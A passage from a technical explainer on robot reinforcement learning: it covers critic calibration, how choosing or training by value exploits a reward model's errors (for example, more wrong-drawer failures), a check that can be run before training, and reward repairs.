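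*Cal-QL* addresses a problem with continuing a robot's training after CQL. Suppose a demonstrator's policy has a value of 0.60 in some state, but CQL has lowered the estimate for the learned policy to 0.20. If the robot then tries a new action with a true value of 0.30, the action looks like an improvement, and training may replace a good policy with a worse one.

To prevent this, *Cal-QL* changes the penalty's first average to:

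E_(a∼π)[max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s))]

V_ref is the value of the reference policy, such as the one that produced the data. The penalty stops pushing Q down once Q falls below V_ref, but the other parts of the loss can still lower it, so V_ref is not a hard minimum.

*Cal-QL* calls a critic calibrated if its average value for the learned policy's actions is at least as high as the reference policy's value. This condition sets only a lower limit, so it does not require predicted returns to match realised returns. If the reference value is 0.60, a critic that outputs 0.95 satisfies the condition even when the learned policy succeeds only half the time, which makes the prediction 0.45 too high.

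The reference value is also specific to one robot. If demonstrators succeeded from firm grasps 80% of the time on the old arm, V_ref for those grasps is 0.80. The same behaviour might succeed only half the time on a new arm. If the laboratory retrains the critic for the new arm but keeps the old reference, the penalty switches off as soon as Q falls below 0.80, although the true value is 0.50. The laboratory should therefore re-estimate V_ref from attempts on the new arm.

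## What happens when a policy is optimised against wrong values

The calibration tests described so far compare a critic's values with what a robot already does. Once the robot chooses actions by those values, or trains on them, it does more of whatever the critic scores highly, including bad actions that the critic overrates.

### Why the highest of several values is usually too high

Suppose a policy proposes K grasps that are all equally good. The critic's estimate for each grasp is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The robot executes the grasp with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error because the true values are equal.

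| Number of candidates | Average overestimate for the winner |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

If every grasp has a true value of 0.50 and σ is 0.10, the best-scoring of 16 grasps gets an estimated value of about 0.68. The average error over all 16 is still zero, so a laboratory that tests calibration on every proposed grasp would miss this overestimate. It has to test the grasps that the robot executes.

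Usually some grasps really are better than others. If their true values vary with a standard deviation of s, and E_K is the factor in the table, the winner's true value exceeds the average by:

E_K · s²/√(s² + σ²)

The critic overestimates the winner by:

E_K · σ²/√(s² + σ²)

Suppose a robot chooses the highest-rated of 16 candidate grasps, whose true values have a standard deviation of s = 0.05, using a critic whose errors have a standard deviation of σ = 0.10. On average, the chosen grasp's true value is 0.04 above the candidates' average, and the critic overestimates it by 0.16. A recalibration map can remove this overestimate by moving each of the critic's values four-fifths of the way to the average, but the robot still chooses the same grasp.

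Under these assumptions, choosing by value never hurts on average, however noisy the critic is. It does harm when the critic badly overrates a few unusual actions. Suppose two in every 100 proposed grasps always fail, but the critic scores them above all the others. The robot then picks a failing grasp whenever the candidates include one, which happens 18% of the time with ten candidates, 64% with 50 and 87% with 100. Using a lower bound from an ensemble of critics helps only if their scores for those grasps differ.

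Nakamoto and colleagues measured the effect of K in a simulated task in which an arm puts an eggplant in a basket. The policy, Octo-small, succeeded in 49% of attempts without guidance. They compared two critics, one trained with implicit Q-learning and the other with Cal-QL, which penalises high values for actions that are rare in the data.

| Candidates | Success with the implicit Q-learning critic | Success with the Cal-QL critic |
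| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 59% | 77% |
| 30 | 47% | 81% |
| 50 | 42% | 84% |
| 100 | 35% | 63% |

The researchers attribute the decline with implicit Q-learning to exploitation of the critic's errors. With the more cautious critic, the policy kept improving up to 50 candidates, and at 100 it still did better than without guidance. On a second task, picking up a can, performance did not decline steadily with either critic.

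A change of scene can alter these results. If a new lamp makes the critic misjudge the distance between gripper and cup, its errors differ between candidates, and it may overrate more of the bad ones. A candidate count that worked in the old scene may then be too high.

Overrated actions do more damage if their values also enter the critic's training targets. Yang and colleagues avoid this in OVOGO by computing targets only from actions the robot took. Newly generated actions affect the critic only through comparisons, and a comparison has no effect once the preferred action's value leads by 1, the largest return possible in their tasks. Without this safeguard, the critic's values for neighbouring actions spread much further apart.

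### How training reweights outcomes

Choosing among candidates leaves the policy unchanged, while training on scores changes how often the policy produces each outcome. A common training objective rewards high scores but penalises departures from the old policy:

E_new[score] − β·KL(new ‖ old)

KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. Let outcome i have the score r_i, the old probability p_i and the new probability q_i. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing, so r_i − β·ln(q_i/p_i) is the same for every outcome. Solving for q_i gives:

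q_i = p_i·exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j p_j·exp(r_j/β)

The new policy is therefore the old policy multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Consider an invented robot that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It sometimes opens the wrong drawer, and a reward model scores this almost as highly as success. With β = 0.5, training has this effect:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/β) | Share after |
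| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.30 | 1.82 | 46% |

Success nearly doubles, but the robot also opens the wrong drawer more often, even though the model scores success highest. Both outcomes become more common because they score above the average attempt, which gets 0.45. When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and the outcomes that become more common are exactly those that score above average. With the same β and a correct reward of 1 for success and 0 for any failure, the robot would have succeeded in 60% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 7%.

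The order of the two highest scores matters more as β gets smaller. The next table shows the calculation with the scores above and with the scores for success and wrong drawer swapped.

| β | Success, original scores | Wrong drawer, original scores | Success, swapped scores | Wrong drawer, swapped scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 31% | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 33% | 42% | 57% |
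| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 9% | 91% |

With the swapped scores, success rises and then collapses. Someone who stopped at β = 0.1 would see it increase from 17% to 42% and might conclude that the reward model was working.

The formula also shows which calibration errors affect the policy. Adding 0.3 to every score has no effect, because the extra factor cancels. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a critic whose values are too far apart makes the policy favour high-scoring actions more strongly than the engineer intended. An error that affects only one kind of failure changes how often that failure occurs.

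### CriticHack: success and failure rise together

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on learned rewards and measured their behaviour using the simulator's own record, which the reward models never received. In the drawer task, the robot succeeded if it opened the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 millimetres further.

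The main reward model was RoboMeter, which also appears in RoboValue. It received the instruction and eight images of each attempt, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last image. The second reward model, RoboReward-8B, graded attempts from 1 to 5. As a control, the researchers trained the same initial policy with the true opening of the middle drawer as the reward. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, and each test used the same 512 starting conditions.

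The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table gives the average change in percentage points. RoboMeter's own training recipe adds up predicted progress and ends the attempt when the model detects success.

| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboMeter | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
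| RoboMeter's own training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose in all five RoboMeter runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. The difference from the control was 9.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 5.4 to 13.0. Adding three more runs for each reward reduced the difference to 8.3 points. The effect was smaller with another initial policy and drawer layout, where RoboMeter raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. In that setting, a reward for true progress raised success by 13.3 points and left wrong-object failures about the same.

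The researchers then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training. They matched the cabinet, drawer openings and cameras to the simulation. Each row covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on RoboMeter | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The wrong-object rate was 14.2 points higher after RoboMeter training than after control training (interval about 4 to 25 points). Success rates improved with both rewards, so counting only successes would have missed this difference.

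These experiments provide evidence about optimisation but not about the effects of changing the robot. The reward models scored the policy's attempts in its training scene, and no experiment compared scores before and after a change of arm. The models also scored finished attempts, whereas a value function predicts future outcomes.

### Why a good accuracy score hid the problem

RoboMeter separated successes from failures well by the usual measure, AUROC, which is the share of success–failure pairs ranked in the right order. Its AUROC on the initial policy's attempts was 0.850, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

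Splitting the failures by type gives a different picture. Against wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539, close to guessing. Against all other failures it was 0.914. Only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, were wrong-object failures, so the easy comparisons dominate the average:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even a perfect result on that hard comparison would not have ruled out the problem, because wrong-object failures become more common whenever they score above the average attempt. On the same attempts, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, while the average over all attempts was 0.32.

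RoboMeter's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues rescored recorded attempts with the instruction "pick up the cup", every type of outcome averaged below 0.02. When they asked for the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer scored 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for attempts that opened the top one. The researchers recommend training reward models on recordings of the same action applied to the wrong object.

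The researchers also trained the policy in a more restricted way, letting it choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that determine its movements. In one such run, training on RoboMeter's scores reduced successes from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts and raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54. Training on the true reward gave 54 successes. The drop under RoboMeter matches the collapse in the calculation with swapped scores, because the noise patterns that RoboMeter scored highest mostly led to the wrong drawer.

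### A check before training

Because the formula needs only the initial policy's attempts and their scores, a laboratory can look for the problem before training:

1. Run the initial policy from the starting positions used for evaluation.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace.

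In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the check compares these failures with the average over all attempts. In the second task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stands nearby. The initial policy mostly picks a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaces stacking the target, and the check compares decoy stacks with target stacks.

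Luo and colleagues made a prediction for three arrangements before training on RoboMeter.

| Arrangement | Prediction for decoy stacks | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | Rise | 20% | 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | No rise | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red or blue decoy | No rise | 18% | 0% |

RoboMeter gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. In the first arrangement, that position held the decoy, and decoy stacks averaged 0.67 compared with 0.55 for target stacks. Training on the true reward in the same arrangement eliminated decoy stacks. In the third arrangement, training included both decoy colours, and RoboMeter's combined preference was for the target's position.

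The check was correct in all nine of the paper's main studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real arm, a person can label the attempts from video. In the Franka recordings of the initial policy, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and all attempts averaged 0.10, so the check predicted the same problem from real images.

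A laboratory with a new arm would have to repeat the check, because both the scores and the mix of outcomes can change. Suppose the invented drawer robot gets a weaker arm that succeeds in 5% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 5% and fails in other ways in 90%. If the scores and β stay the same, optimisation raises the share of wrong drawers from 5% to 10.6%, a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.6 on the old arm. The weaker arm's many low-scoring failures reduce the average score, so any failure that looks like progress scores further above it.

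The check covers only the failures that someone thought to label separately, such as the fallen cups in the earlier example.

### Repairing the reward

Training more gently did not stop wrong-object failures from increasing. Starting from the second initial policy, they had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds of RoboMeter training, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. The researchers therefore changed the reward.

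The repair removes credit for moving objects not named in the instruction. After each simulated attempt, the software restores the recorded state for each of the eight images, puts every unnamed object back in its starting position and renders the image again. RoboMeter then scores the new images. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show the drawer in its original position, so the attempt no longer looks like progress.

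In the drawer task, the repaired reward scored wrong-object failures at 0.19 on average, below the overall average of 0.27. Training on it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true drawer opening. On the Franka, these policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and made wrong-object failures in 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, training on the repaired reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%.

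Two controls show that the reset was responsible. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back left 47 to 91 decoy stacks in 128 attempts. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, reduced successes in the drawer task from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. Successful attempts usually nudged another drawer, so they lost their reward under this rule.

Re-rendering needs a simulator but no outcome labels. A laboratory that has labels can instead train a small success classifier. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled attempts and used it as the reward for the second initial policy. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. The classifier was specific to that task, so another task would need its own labels.

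### Choosing actions by value in a new scene

Value guidance has also helped in changed scenes even though nobody had shown that the values were calibrated. Nakamoto and colleagues used one Q-function to choose among 50 actions proposed by Octo-small-1.5 on a real WidowX arm. In each scene, they ran 40 attempts with guidance and 40 without.

| Scene | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
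| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar table, new combinations of objects | 9 | 14 |
| Table lowered by an inch, new combinations of objects | 13 | 25 |
| Unfamiliar table, new combinations of objects | 7 | 14 |

Total successes rose from 29 to 53 in 120 attempts. The Q-function was trained with rewards of −1 for most steps and 0 for the last three, so its outputs were not success probabilities. It only had to identify better actions, such as keeping the gripper closed until a mushroom was over the cloth. Its training data included recordings from a WidowX, so the experiment tested new scenes but not a new robot.

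Guidance also depends on the candidate actions. In the simulated eggplant task, choosing randomly among Octo-small's proposals gave 49% success, the same as no guidance, while choosing by the critic's values gave 84%. When the proposals were random movements, choosing with the same critic never succeeded.

A later study did not find the same benefit for every policy. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) combined Nakamoto and colleagues' Q-function with the policy OpenVLA on four simulated WidowX tasks, and the combination did worse than OpenVLA alone. Nakamoto and colleagues had reported a small gain on the same four tasks, from 5% to 7%. OpenVLA alone succeeded far more often in the later study, at about 38%. The Q-function may therefore have had more good actions to replace with worse ones, but neither study tested this explanation.

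Kwok and colleagues trained a scoring model on 20 million comparisons between proposed actions. The preferred action in each pair was the one closer to what a human demonstrator had done, so the score measures similarity to a demonstrator, not expected return. Choosing actions by this score raised success over OpenVLA alone by 25 percentage points on a real WidowX with unfamiliar instructions, objects and clutter, and by 9 points on the familiar simulated tasks.

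A critic that ranks well on average can still make a policy worse at some tasks. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to decide which of two images shows more progress, using data that included failures of the policy it would guide. On simulated kitchen tasks, it chose correctly in 94% of all test pairs and 91% of those with unfamiliar objects.

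To guide a policy, the system samples 100 action sequences and keeps the five that differ most from one another. A video model predicts where each one leads, and the critic compares every pair of predicted final images. The system chooses the sequence with the most votes. On a real arm, this raised successes from 23 to 32 in 50 attempts at stacking a cup on a block, and from 11 to 16 in 50 attempts at picking up a Lego brick. With a critic trained without examples of failure, the arm succeeded only 12 times on the Lego task.

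Across 18 simulated tasks, average success rose from 43.6% to 49.5%, but it fell on five. The success rate dropped from 69.6% to 56.8% for moving an object from the counter to the stove, and from 88.8% to 75.7% for moving one from the sink to the counter. Errors in predicted video can't explain these losses, because the simulator rendered the exact result of each candidate. Keeping the five most different sequences may have contributed, since it favours unusual actions over the policy's typical ones, which already worked well on these tasks. Sudhakar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

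Value guidance can also have no effect because the values barely differ. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small value network on a VLA's recorded attempts and used it to guide a search through action sequences. On five sets of LIBERO tasks, the search did about as well overall as one without values. In many of the difficult failures, the search ran out of time at its first decision, where the predicted values were too close to favour any action.

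### Guidance and training on a new robot

Most evidence from new robots involves retraining. When Kwok and colleagues adapted OpenVLA to a different simulated robot set-up, retraining both the policy and the scoring model gave 7% higher success than retraining the policy alone. This shows that a retrained scoring model can be useful, but it is only weak evidence about one that a laboratory reuses unchanged.

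Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions*, used 7,265 recorded attempts, including failures, to adapt a world model to a pair of simulated Franka arms with multi-fingered hands, a robot absent from its original training. The model represents the movements of people and different robots in a shared code, learned from pairs of consecutive images. Planning with it improved results on hand manipulation by up to 46.7% over planning with a model that encoded each robot's commands separately. The shared-code model's results improved as the original training included more kinds of bodies, while the other model's got worse. The experiment compared two ways of predicting an action's outcome, so the gain does not show that a value function transferred.

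None of these experiments used an unchanged value function to choose actions on a robot outside its training data. The closest evidence on training in a new scene is the earlier work by Wang, Fang and Hager, in which predicted rewards usually but not always improved the policy.

A laboratory can measure the effect of guidance on its own robot by alternating attempts with and without it from the same starting positions. If guidance raises success from 24% to 44%, as it did overall for Nakamoto and colleagues, about 85 attempts of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recording how each attempt failed would also reveal a trade-off like the one in the drawer task, although detecting rare failures would take more attempts.
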